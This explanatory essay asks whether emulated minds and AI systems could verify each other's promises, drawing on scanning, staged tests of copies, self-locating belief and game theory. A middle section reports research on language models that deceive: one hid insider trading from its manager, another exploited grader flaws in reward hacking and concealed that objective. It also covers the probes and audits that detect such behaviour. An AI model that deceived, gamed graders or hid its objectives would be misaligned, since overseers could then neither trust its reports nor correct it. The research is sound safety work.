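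A model can also predict brain activity without explaining it. In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos, and it could predict how neurons would respond to kinds of images that weren't in its training data. If someone built an equally good predictor for borrowers, a lender could use it to estimate her chances of being repaid, but she might learn nothing from it about why a borrower would pay.

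### Whether a preserved brain still holds its memories

Flies share an instinct to walk towards food, but a promise depends on what one person remembers and cares about. Verifying a promise from a preserved brain would therefore require the brain's structure to contain that person's memories in a recoverable form.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in lasting patterns of connections and their strengths. Fewer, 46%, thought that a perfect snapshot of an animal's brain, including its individual molecules, would make it possible in principle to read at least one specific memory, such as a password or the way through a maze. About a third disagreed.

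The researchers then asked about a brain preserved under ideal conditions, using chemical fixation followed by deep cooling. The median estimate was a 41% chance that the brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but respondents disagreed sharply, with answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median chance that an emulation made from such a brain could reproduce the animal's long-term memories was 40%. It rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the activity of that animal's brain cells beforehand.

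These figures are informed guesses, and only about one in thirteen of those invited responded. Memory specialists gave a median estimate of 30% for decoding memories, compared with 50% among the other neuroscientists, but there were too few specialists to rule out chance. The typical respondent expected somebody to emulate a worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125.

For verifying promises, the reasons for doubt matter more than the dates. When the survey asked what a snapshot would lack, 43% of respondents chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. If they are right, an investigator would need to know a lot about a borrower's life to tell which pattern in his brain was the memory of a loan. This practical difficulty is separate from the externalist's claim that a thought's content may depend on things outside the head.

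An emulation might also contain a memory that nobody knows how to find. The lender could ask the copy what he had promised, but she would then be relying on his word again, just as if she had asked the original.

### Using one mind to read another

Hanson assumes that engineers will be able to copy brains long before they understand them. In his imagined economy, they can make only a limited set of small changes to an emulation, because they don't know how to reorganise something so complicated. Nobody there could translate a pattern of brain activity into a thought. Hanson's proposal for mind-reading avoids the need for translation by putting matching areas of two emulated brains into matching states.

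The proposal is brief, but a lender might, for example, let part of her own emulated brain take on the activity of the corresponding part of the borrower's. If that activity amounted to dread of next month's payment, she might feel something like dread. Her own mind would interpret the activity without her having to analyse it, much as people can recognise a tune without being able to write down the notes.

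This would work best between copies of the same person, whose brains start out identical. Two strangers' brains don't match neuron for neuron, so somebody would first have to work out which parts correspond. The lender would also keep her own memories, which might change how the borrowed activity felt. A man's thought of his mother might give her a vague sense of warmth, or remind her of her own mother.

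Hanson claims only that emulations could read the *surface* of each other's minds. That would help a driver find out whether a hitchhiker was planning to cheat her, but not how he would react in town to a situation he hadn't thought about. To learn that, she would have to imagine the situation while in his state of mind, and she might instead imagine how she herself would react.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä doubts that greater intelligence would be enough for advanced AI systems to verify each other's commitments. People are far more intelligent than salamanders, but nobody could predict from a snapshot of a salamander's brain what the animal will do next, let alone what it will want in an hour. Complex minds may likewise remain opaque to much more capable ones. She adds that humans may even have an advantage over AI systems, because their shared evolutionary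 history adapted them to reading one another, whereas AI systems may differ greatly in design.

Leskelä considers two ways round the problem. Very capable systems might discover simpler designs for a mind and rebuild themselves to be easier to read, especially if this made others more willing to trade with them. Alternatively, a mind might consist of separate modules that others could inspect one at a time. She doubts that anyone could separate a capable mind's parts so neatly. For example, a module that keeps honest accounts can only be as reliable as the modules that supply its figures.

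If a group of systems with similar abilities can't read each other, Leskelä imagines, they could jointly build an arbitrator that can read them all. It would have vastly more computing power than any of them and probably no goals of its own. They would watch each other during its construction so that none could secretly bias it. The arbitrator would then report whether a party meant to keep a commitment. It wouldn't punish anyone who broke one, which might make it acceptable to parties who would never submit to a common government.

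Leskelä doesn't know how much more capable such an arbitrator would have to be. If the salamander is any guide, even a huge advantage might not let it read intentions directly. She expects it to rely partly on each party's origins and history, and on small inconsistencies in behaviour. It would also have to become more capable as its clients did.

All this would be expensive. If ten traders would each gain $1 million from deals they dare not make without verification, together they could afford an arbitrator that cost $8 million, but not one that cost $12 million. Leskelä suggests the expense might be temporary, if the parties needed the arbitrator only until they had settled their most dangerous disagreements. They would also have to trust a reading that none of them could check, a more extreme version of Bostrom and Shulman's worry about a public that has to take its inspectors' word.

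A less demanding arrangement would use existing trust. In Leskelä's example, one agent can read a second because they share many of the same modules, and the second trusts a third because of their past dealings. The second can then vouch for the first and third to each other. Longer chains would be riskier. If each link were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all five links in a chain would be right only about 77% of the time.

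### Networks that hide nothing from their owners

Researchers can study interpretation separately from scanning in artificial neural networks, because the networks' owners can already see everything inside them. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, turns text into long lists of numbers and puts them through many layers of arithmetic to predict the next word. A researcher can record all these numbers, called activations. She can also repeat a calculation exactly, or change one number and see the effect. If complete access were enough to read a mind, she should easily be able to tell when a language model is being deceptive.

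One of the simplest tools is a linear probe, which works much like the classifiers that researchers use on brain scans. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give a score. Researchers choose the weights so that deceptive answers in the training examples score higher than honest ones. A real probe uses thousands of activations, but if there were only two, with weights of 2 and −1, activations of 3 and 1 would give a score of 5, and activations of 1 and 3 would give −1.

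Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on one of Meta's Llama models in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on simple material, such as statements the model had processed under instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested the probes in more realistic situations. In one, the model played a stock trader and hid from its manager that it had traded on inside information. Given one deceptive and one honest answer chosen at random, the probe scored the deceptive one higher between 96% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the test. The corresponding figure for single messages in Lee's brain-scanning study was 56.6%.

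When the researchers set the probe to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. They still judged it too weak to be a robust defence. Deception may be rare, and if only one answer in a thousand were deceptive, about nine out of ten alarms would be false. The researchers also set the false-alarm rate using conversations that had nothing to do with deception, and the probe might raise more false alarms on honest answers about fraud.

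A probe also shows only that the activations contain information correlated with deception. The network might not be using that information, as with the signal in Dennett's locust. In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues tested several lie-detection methods on more than 70,000 true and false answers from four language models. The methods consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially when nothing in the conversation showed that the model was lying, which is when someone who had only a promiser's word would most need help.

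In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for something closer to a motive. They taught a language model about supposed flaws in the automated graders that developers use in training, then trained it to exploit some of them. One invented flaw was that graders gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. The model learned to give whatever answers it expected to score well, even when that meant exploiting flaws it hadn't been trained to exploit. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

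Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only talk to it, did not. One useful tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each long list of activations as a combination of a few "features". Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it, and some of this model's features concerned the graders' preferences.

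This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to find a concealed motive, but the teams had access to more than the model's mechanism. They could also search the documents that had taught the model about the graders, which described the graders' supposed flaws in plain English. A lender scanning a borrower's mind would have no comparable record of everything that shaped the borrower.

*AuditBench*, a larger 2026 test by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, used 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden tendencies and not to admit to it. One tendency was a secret loyalty to a particular country. An AI investigator tried to identify the tendencies with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internal workings sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only let it question the model. It also found tendencies more easily when a model had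 learned them from written descriptions than from examples of the behaviour. People probably acquire much of their character from examples, by watching others and by going unpunished when they misbehave.

### From networks to brains

In both brains and networks, it is hard to tell lies apart from things that accompany them. Recording more neurons wouldn't solve this, because researchers already record everything in a network and still have to check whether a probe detects deception or merely talk of deception. In both cases, they also need examples whose true explanation they already know. Marks and colleagues could check the teams' answers because they had put the objective in the network themselves. Nobody could ethically do the same to a person, and people's real motives are often mixed.

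The probe's high scores don't easily carry over to people. Researchers can run a language model on thousands of examples and return it to the same state before each one, whereas a living borrower would get tired and remember the earlier questions. It is also unclear whether a language model that writes "I will pay" has anything like a person's settled plan. Even if a probe detected such a model's false statements perfectly, the pattern it relied on might be unrelated to how a human brain represents an intention to cheat.

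An emulation of a human brain would fall in between. Its owner could record everything in it and restart it from the same moment, as with a language model, so researchers could gather far more evidence than a living volunteer could provide. But its mechanism would still be a brain's, with the original person's memories and mixed motives. A probe trained on one emulation should work on a fresh copy, since the two would be identical. The probe might stop working as learning changed the copy's brain. Researchers would then need new examples of the copy's lies and honest statements to retrain it.

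## Testing copies of a mind in staged situations

An emulation, like a chess program, may be easier to run than to read. Its owner could copy it, put the copies in situations where they would benefit from breaking their word, and watch what they do.

### Shulman's proposal

Shulman was interested in what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group has to be sure of its members' loyalties, and his way of making sure would also suit an employer. Suppose a bank wants to hire an emulated clerk called Daniel to look after its clients' money. It would proceed roughly as follows:

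1. The bank saves Daniel's state at a particular moment. The file holds his motives, loyalties and dispositions as they are then, so every copy starts with them.
2. It runs some copies and gives them exhaustive psychological tests.
3. It puts copies in staged situations. For example, a stranger might offer them money to alter a client's records.
4. It observes the emulation software directly to get a clearer picture of Daniel's loyalties.
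5. If it is satisfied, it starts working copies from the saved file.
6. It deletes each working copy after a limited time, before experience can change the copy's values, and replaces it with a fresh one.

The copies that go to work start from the file as it was before the tests, so they don't remember being tested. The results therefore apply to them only for about as long as the test copies ran. If every test lasted an hour, the bank has learned only how Daniel behaves in his first hour. Before trusting him with a week's work, it should run some test copies for a week.

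Shulman doesn't explain how anyone would interpret the software in the fourth step, and interpreting it has all the difficulties of a reading scan. The staged situations avoid those difficulties, so they would have to provide most of the evidence.

Daniel also has to accept deletion. Shulman thinks some people would. A person who cares mainly about psychological similarity might think that being replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. Someone else might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country, knowing that other copies will carry on her projects. Competition would favour people who accept deletion, because an employer could restart them at their most alert for every task.

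### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system could share at little cost. Hanson doubts that values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change along with their skills, and detecting and correcting the differences could be expensive.

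Deleting copies early avoids that expense, but the bank loses what they learn. If Daniel starts afresh every morning, he never learns that a particular client pads his expenses, and never works out a faster way to check them. The bank could let its copies specialise, but Hanson sees no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind afterwards. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a copy trained for that job. A year's experience also makes a specialist somewhat different from the man the bank tested.

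Hanson also doubts that anyone could make people much more loyal without losing something else, such as mental agility, because evolution and culture have long been adapting human minds to work in loyal teams.

He thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. Before its copies exist, an emulation could agree to the resources each would start with and to ending each one when it could no longer pay for its computer, among other terms. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, so applying the same rules among copies of one person would cost little extra.

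Hanson seems right about ordinary work. If the bank can find out when Daniel steals, a contract with a penalty is cheaper than hundreds of staged bribes. The bank may still need to test whether he would commit thefts that nobody could detect.

### Simulations and safes

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes emulations who agree that they may sometimes find themselves in simulated surroundings that they can't distinguish from reality at the time. An emulation in an unusual situation will therefore suspect that its surroundings are simulated. Hanson expects this suspicion to make emulations especially loyal and reliable in such situations.

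Staged situations would then deter misconduct as well as reveal it. Suppose a bribe is worth $10,000 to Daniel, and accepting a staged one would cost him $100,000 in future work. He does better to refuse if the chance that an offer is staged is more than one in eleven. The bank can achieve this by staging slightly more than one bribe for every ten real ones.

Rare temptations are even easier to police. Suppose a clerk gets a real chance to empty the vault unseen in one career out of a thousand, but the bank stages such a chance in one career out of ten. A clerk who finds the vault open should then be about 99% sure it is a test.

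Hanson also describes a "safe", which lets one emulation convince another of something without revealing it. Suppose a borrower wants a loan to develop a secret invention, but fears that the lender will steal the idea. They each put a short-lived copy of themselves into a sealed computer. The borrower's copy explains the invention to the lender's copy, and the computer outputs only a yes or a no. The lender learns whether she would agree with him if she knew what he knows. She has good reason to believe the answer, because her copy shares her judgement and goals.

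The bank could run its tests in a safe. A copy of the manager could go in with copies of Daniel, watch them respond to bribes, and report only whether he passed, so nobody outside would learn what had tempted him. Hanson suggests that copies of police could similarly search private records and report only the crimes they found.

A safe has weaknesses. The lender's copy sees only what the borrower's copy shows it, and it can't contact anyone outside to check. Repeated use of safes can also reveal more than any single answer does. The answers to fourteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to reveal a four-digit PIN.

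### What a clean record shows

Suppose the bank stages 300 bribes and Daniel refuses them all. If he had a 1% chance of accepting each one, and the trials were independent, the probability that he would refuse all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At any higher rate, 300 refusals would be even less likely. The 95% upper confidence bound on his rate of betrayal is therefore about 1%. When there are no betrayals, three divided by the number of trials approximates this bound well.

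A clerk who takes 1% of bribes will still take about ten if he receives 1,000 real offers. To lower the bound to one betrayal in 1,000, the bank would need about 3,000 clean trials, and to lower it to one in a million, it would need about three million. The bank might be able to run that many trials on copies of the clerk, though no living clerk could sit through them.

Running more copies doesn't automatically provide more trials. An emulation is a computer program, so two copies with the same starting state, inputs and random numbers will do exactly the same thing. The bank would learn no more from running an identical scene 300 times than from running it once. Small variations may not help either. If the bank wrote ten scenes and ran each thirty times with different wallpaper, and the wallpaper made no difference to Daniel, it would effectively have only ten trials, and the upper bound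 would be about 26%.

The copies' sameness is also a problem once they are at work. If a bank employed a thousand unrelated clerks who each had a 1% chance of accepting a certain bribe, a criminal who approached them all would corrupt about ten on average. If the bank employed a thousand exact copies of Daniel and they all received the same offer in the same circumstances, they would all refuse or all accept. If Daniel also had a 1% chance of accepting, the expected number of betrayals would still be ten, but the bank would face a 1% chance that all thousand clerks betrayed it.

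The bank might also pick a copy that passed by luck. Shulman suggests training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, using the best performers as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. Suppose the bank trains 1,000 versions of Daniel, none of the training works, and every version still takes one bribe in ten on average. If each version faces 30 bribes, about 42 of them will refuse every one by luck. The bank should test the copy it picks again on new scenes before trusting it.

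Even 300 varied trials show only how Daniel responds to offers like those in the trials. Suppose one real offer in 200 is of a kind the bank never thought to stage, and Daniel would accept every offer of that kind. He could pass every trial and still accept about five of every 1,000 real offers.

Criminals would also look for those offers. Hanson expects most emulations to fear "mind-theft", in which someone steals a copy of them. A criminal with a stolen copy of Daniel could stage bribes until one worked, then make the same offer to the clerk at the bank.

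### Whether a copy should think it is in a test

These figures assume that Daniel behaves in a test as he would at work. But he may behave better in a test, because he knows the bank stages bribes and he cannot tell whether he is a test copy. If 300 copies are in staged scenes and one is at the bank, and their experiences are exactly alike, it seems natural for each to think it is almost certainly in a test.

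Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, argues that reason requires this. In his story, Dr. Evil is preparing to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never misleads anyone, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

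Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to a duplicate of himself. Elga argues that he should surrender anyway, because he should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original.

Dr. Evil's memories of growing up as Dr. Evil don't show that he is the original, because the duplicate has the same memories. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who spends the night in the boot of a car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first time. So waking with no memory of an earlier awakening gives him no reason to think that it is 1:00.

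Elga's general principle, Indifference, applies to people who know that more than one person, or the same person at more than one time, is having exactly their present experience. Under this principle, they should give equal credence, or degree of belief, to being in each of those positions, provided the positions all belong to the same possible world. The principle therefore doesn't require anyone to take seriously the idea that nothing exists except their own deluded brain in a vat, since that would be a different world.

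To defend the principle, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, but they make the duplicate whichever way it lands. Al knows all this in advance. Elga makes three claims about what he should think when he wakes:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%, because he has learned nothing about how the coin landed.
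2. If he then learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%, because the toss had nothing to do with the duplication.
3. If he learned instead that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 10%.

The conclusion follows by algebra. Let *a* be Al's credence that he is Al. Given the first two claims, his credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al is 0.1*a*, and his credence that it landed tails and he is the duplicate is 0.9(1 − *a*). If he learns that one of these is true, his credence in heads becomes 0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)). By the third claim, this must equal 0.1, so *a* must be one half.

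Elga recognises that the third claim is the controversial one and defends it with a variation. The researchers let only one of the two men wake up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, and the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes is in the position the third claim describes. Elga thinks this man has neither gained nor lost any information about the coin, so he should still give heads a 10% chance. If he trusted his memories, he would conclude that he was Al and that the coin had landed heads. But whoever woke up would reason the same way, and he would be wrong nine times out of ten.

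### Objections to Elga's argument

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that this defence is circular. The man who wakes no longer knows who he is, and he has learned that his identity depends on how the coin landed. Suppose he would otherwise have been 90% confident of being Al. Then "heads and Al" and "tails and duplicate" each start with a credence of 9%, so when he learns that one of them is true, his credence in heads should rise to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he already thought himself equally likely to be either man, which is what Elga set out to prove. Azhar and colleagues still think equal credence is reasonable when there is no reason to favour either possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender.

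Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects to giving precise odds on Al's question about who he is. A roulette player has good reason to give every slot the same probability, but nobody has a comparable reason to put a number on the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Al's question resembles the one about the attack. Al should treat the two possibilities alike, but he could do this by giving each the same range, such as 20% to 80%.

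On this view, the coin becomes uncertain too. Weatherson compares the case to a gambler who rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. A neighbour who knows nothing about horses hears him celebrating and realises he has won. Before the race, she could say that the die had a one-in-six chance of having landed on two. Now that chance depends on how likely the second horse was to win, and she has no idea.

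His other main objection is that the principle fails if there are infinitely many copies, numbered from zero upwards. It would give each number a probability of zero, although every copy is certain to have some number. This problem doesn't arise for a bank with 300 copies, but it does count against Indifference as a universal rule.

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) goes further and argues that no assignment of credence in these cases is rationally compelling. She imagines going to sleep and being replaced by five copies, which spend a year in comas. Each copy has a number (1, 1, 2, 4 or 10) and receives food in proportion to it. When they wake, and before they notice their weight, they must bet on their own number. If they want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will win. But if they think winnings matter more when they go to a heavier copy,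 they should all bet on 10. On Adlam's view, people's credences about which copy they are can only express how much they care about each copy, and reason doesn't settle what they should care about.

Daniel's case differs from Al's because Elga's principle applies only to copies whose experiences are exactly alike, and the bank has to vary its scenes to get more than one real trial. Once the scenes differ, Daniel can ask an ordinary question, such as what proportion of offers like this one come from the bank, just as a shop assistant can ask what proportion of customers are inspectors in disguise. Adlam accepts that reason can constrain the answers to such questions. If Daniel knows that 300 of 301 such offers are staged and that nothing marks out the real one, he should be more than 99% confident that his is staged, whether or not he accepts Elga's principle.

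Her point about caring still matters, because a copy that is sure it is in a test may have nothing to lose. Adlam discusses Boltzmann brains, which form by chance and mostly vanish within a moment. She thinks a person placing a bet could reasonably ignore what such brains would win, since they won't last long enough to enjoy it. Daniel could take the same view of test copies. If the bank will delete them within the hour, he might act as if his choice were real, because only the Daniel at the bank can spend the money. To deter him, the bank would have to reward or punish the test copies, or rely on them to care whether it later hires other copies of Daniel.

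Elga was uncomfortable with the consequences of his principle. Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in the same state as his own, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. The Defense Force could respond by making thousands of brains, and he could respond with millions. The bank and a criminal could start a similar "brain race" over Daniel. If the bank ran 300 copies of him and the criminal ran 3,000 stolen ones, rewarding each copy that took the bribe, a Daniel who knew this and couldn't tell the scenes apart should be about 91% sure he was in one of the criminal's scenes.

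### Whether this is the loyalty the tester wanted

Suppose Daniel refuses bribes because he would hate to cheat a client. Another clerk, Victor, would happily cheat his clients but refuses bribes because he thinks he might be in a test. Both pass all 300 trials. As long as the tests continue and Victor can't recognise them, the bank may do equally well with either man.

The difference appears when Victor becomes convinced that an offer is real. He might hear that the bank has stopped testing to save money, or notice something that would be too expensive to fake. Hanson thinks it would usually cost too much to fill an artificial world with characters who can act intelligently. The bank can stage an open vault cheaply, but a conspiracy of forty colleagues who argue and change their minds might require forty more emulations. Victor could reasonably conclude that such a conspiracy was genuine,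 so testing may be least effective at deterring the most elaborate betrayals.

Victor is disposed to refuse a bribe that might be staged and to accept one that he is sure is real. The trials show only the first disposition. Neither is finkish, because a finkish disposition would vanish when tested, and his stay the same throughout.

The bank can't solve this by telling its working copies that they are at work, because it could tell test copies the same thing. Victor would therefore have no reason to believe it. This reverses the usual problem of promises, since the employer now can't make her word credible to the clerk.

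The bank would do better to make its copies from a file it saved before Victor had heard of staged bribes. Those copies would suspect nothing, and some would probably take the money. But if Daniel passed the same test, the result would apply only to copies that were equally unsuspecting. Once he learned about the tests, he would have a new reason to behave well whenever he might be watched, and he might resent the bank enough to behave badly when he thought no one was watching.

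An inspector could also look inside the software to see whether a copy was wondering if it was in a test. That would help to tell Daniel from Victor, but it would require reading the copy's thoughts, which staged situations were supposed to make unnecessary.

How much this matters depends on the job. A bank can employ Victor if it will always be able to stage another bribe. A country choosing someone to command its army should be more careful, because a commander who has seized power no longer has to worry that his employers are testing him.

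### What testers owe the copies

If emulations are conscious, running 300 trials means deceiving 300 people, frightening some of them and then deleting them all. Shulman sets aside whether emulations are conscious, since they could do human work either way. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), complained that Hanson tacitly assumes in his book that emulations are as human as anyone else. Caplan thinks they wouldn't be conscious. If he is right, the bank's tests don't harm the copies.

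But the bank could not be sure of that. A copy of Daniel would say he was conscious, as the living Daniel does, and the bank would have no obvious way to check. If it thought there was even a one-in-ten chance he was right, it would have a strong reason not to terrify him 300 times to get a slightly better estimate.

Deletion may be the lesser harm. According to Hanson, emulations would regard ending a copy after a short task as choosing not to remember part of their lives, rather than as death. In *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book in Reason, the reviewer quotes his remark that losing a copy made a few hours ago would usually be "a rather small loss" and responds, "Really?" Daniel might agree with Hanson when he signs the contract, but agree with the reviewer when he realises that he is the copy and will soon be deleted.

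The bank could avoid the dispute by retiring its test copies to a slower speed. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, even at very low speeds. At a thousandth of normal speed, 300 retired copies would together cost less than a third as much as one working clerk. Each copy would still have a future, though it would experience less than nine hours per year.

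Retirement wouldn't make up for what happened during the tests. To find out whether Daniel would betray a client to save his daughter, the bank would have to convince a copy of him that she was in danger, and the copy's fear would be as real as if she were. The results could also be dangerous to Daniel, because anyone who knows exactly what would make him betray a client also knows how to make him do it. In another post, Caplan imagined owners using what they had learned about a mind to threaten all its copies with pain unless they worked to their full potential (Econlib, 2016).

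The copies might be able to resist testing. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a work of fiction, sets out the terms on which a copied man will work for anyone who runs him. He insists on access to communications, and copies without it have no incentive to cooperate. The FAQ also warns that anyone who runs him secretly will eventually have to delete him to keep the secret. A test copy of such a man might notice that it was cut off and refuse to take part.

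*Secure homes for digital people* proposes legal and technical protection against copying a person or returning them to an earlier state without their permission. A tamper-resistant device would help enforce this, using a counter that goes up each time it signs a message. Shulman's tests involve both copying people and returning them to earlier states, so under this protection the bank would need Daniel's permission first.

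If Daniel agreed, every copy from a later scan would remember agreeing and would know that the next bribe might be staged. The bank could get unsuspecting copies by using a scan from before it asked him, but those copies would wake up in a test they had no memory of agreeing to.

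## What agents who can read each other can agree on

The bank can test Daniel by staging bribes, but he can't stage a test for the bank. One-sided testing is enough when only one side could cheat. In many agreements either side could cheat, so each would like to read the other before going ahead.

Suppose two coin collectors, Nora and Felix, arrange a swap by post. Each owns a coin worth $100 to its owner and $200 to the other. They have to post the coins on the same day, they will never deal with each other again, and nobody else will hear if one of them cheats. If both post, each ends up with a coin worth $200. If neither does, each still has a coin worth $100. If only Felix posts, Nora has both coins, worth $300 to her, and Felix has nothing.

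Whatever Felix does, Nora is $100 better off if she keeps her coin. The same is true of Felix, so if they both care only about their own gain, they keep their coins and each misses out on $100. Game theorists call this a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In units of $300, a player gets 1 for exploiting the other, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if both defect (cheat), and 0 for being exploited.

### Gauthier's two kinds of people

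Gauthier thought that people who could read each other would escape the prisoner's dilemma. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) sets out his argument, which begins with the "Foole" in Hobbes's *Leviathan*. The Foole sees no reason to keep an agreement when he would gain by breaking it.

The Foole is what Gauthier calls a straightforward maximiser, someone who always does whatever is best for himself given what other people do. A constrained maximiser also wants to do well for herself, but she will keep her side of a fair arrangement if she expects the others to keep theirs and everyone gains by it. She posts her coin even if she is sure that Felix's is already on its way. But if she expects Felix to cheat, she keeps her coin, as the Foole would.

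If everyone could see each other's dispositions, people would benefit from being constrained. Two constrained collectors would swap and have $200 each, while nobody would post a coin to a straightforward maximiser. If dispositions were invisible, the Foole would do better, because he could pass for an honest man. Gauthier thought real people were translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty.

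Whether constraint pays among translucent people depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for an honest man and gets exploited. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Everyone gets at least 1/3 from a meeting unless someone exploits them, so it is easiest to count gains and losses from there:

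1. A constrained maximiser meets another with probability *r*, and with probability *p* they cooperate and she gains an extra 1/3. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − *r*, and with probability *q* he exploits her and she loses 1/3. Her expected payoff is 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.
2. A straightforward maximiser gains only when he meets a constrained maximiser and exploits her, which brings him an extra 2/3. His expected payoff is 1/3 + 2*rq*/3.
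3. The first payoff is larger if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*, which simplifies to *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*.
4. Dividing both sides by *rq* gives *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, *p* must therefore be more than three times *q*. Suppose constrained collectors recognise each other 60% of the time. If cheats fool them 15% of the time, the ratio is 4, and a constrained collector can expect $122.50 from a meeting, compared with $115 for a cheat. If cheats fool them 25% of the time, the ratio is only 2.4, and a constrained collector can expect $117.50, compared with $125 for a cheat.

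A mind scan could raise *p* and lower *q*. If it brought them to 90% and 5%, the ratio *p*/*q* would be 18, and people would do better by being constrained as long as more than about 6% of the population were constrained.

Constraint is hardest to start where it is rare. If one person in ten is constrained, the ratio has to exceed 11, and even if almost everyone is, it has to exceed 2. Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single person joining a population that follows fixed rules rather than choosing rationally. The formula does treat *r* as given, but if everyone is deciding what sort of person to be, *r* depends on what they all decide. With a ratio of 4, constraint pays if more than a third of people choose it, so a population could settle on either honesty or cheating, depending on which it expects. Better scanning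 lowers the number of honest people needed to tip the balance, but it doesn't ensure that there will be enough of them.

### How accurate the reading has to be

Gauthier's *p* and *q* describe meetings, but an engineer would want to know how good the scanner has to be. Suppose each collector scans the other, a constrained collector posts her coin if and only if the other one passes, and the scanner's errors are independent of each other. Then one constrained collector may pass the scan while the other fails, a case the calculation above left out. The one who failed posts her coin and gets nothing back, although her partner is constrained too.

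Posting a coin always costs $100 and receiving one always brings $200, so we can add up the gains and losses separately. Constrained people earn more than straightforward ones if the scanner passes them more than 1 + 1/*r* times as often. This is the same threshold as before, but it now applies to the scanner.

A scanner that correctly identified 90% of constrained people and 90% of unconstrained people would pass the constrained nine times as often, so people would do better by being constrained if more than one person in eight already were. At 71% accuracy for both groups, the best result for decoding hidden arithmetic, it would pass the constrained about 2.4 times as often, and people would do better by being constrained only if roughly 70% already were.

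### What faces give away

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that people already have a crude scanner of this sort. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating will keep an agreement even at a loss. Guilt and sympathy also show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake, so other people can recognize those who feel them and choose them as partners. On this account, the hitchhiker's blush would help a man with a conscience.

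Frank expected some cheats to persist, because checking people takes effort and few will bother where nearly everyone is honest. Cheats who can imitate the signs of honesty then do well until they are common enough to make checking worthwhile again.

He tested the idea with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in an experiment they published in 1993. Strangers talked in small groups for up to half an hour, then privately played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others and predicted what each would do. About 74% of choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time. Predictions of defection were right 57% of the time, more than twice the roughly 26% expected from random guessing.

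That is remarkable after half an hour's conversation, but it does not satisfy the formula. The percentages imply that participants expected cooperation from about 89% of those who cooperated and about 60% of those who defected. The ratio is 1.5, but constraint needs more than 2 even where almost everyone is constrained. The comparison is rough, because people who cooperate in a laboratory may not be constrained maximisers. Still, it suggests that people who can read only faces miss too many cheats.

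People who can only watch are worse at predicting who will cooperate. Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven reported in 2012 on people who watched contestants play a prisoner's dilemma on a television game show. On average, the viewers rated players who went on to cooperate only seven percentage points more likely to cooperate than players who didn't.

Capraro and Halpern (2016) explain why so many people cooperate in such experiments by appealing to translucency, the idea that a player may believe her decision to cheat could show, for example because the other player senses her guilt. Game theorists usually assume instead that if one player changes her mind, the other's choice stays the same. Suppose Felix will post his coin unless he notices that Nora means to cheat. She gets $200 if she posts. If she decides to cheat, she gets $300 if he doesn't notice and $100 if he does. She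 should therefore post if the chance that he will notice is more than one half, even if she isn't a constrained maximiser. But her guilt has to show before Felix posts his coin.

### Programs that read each other

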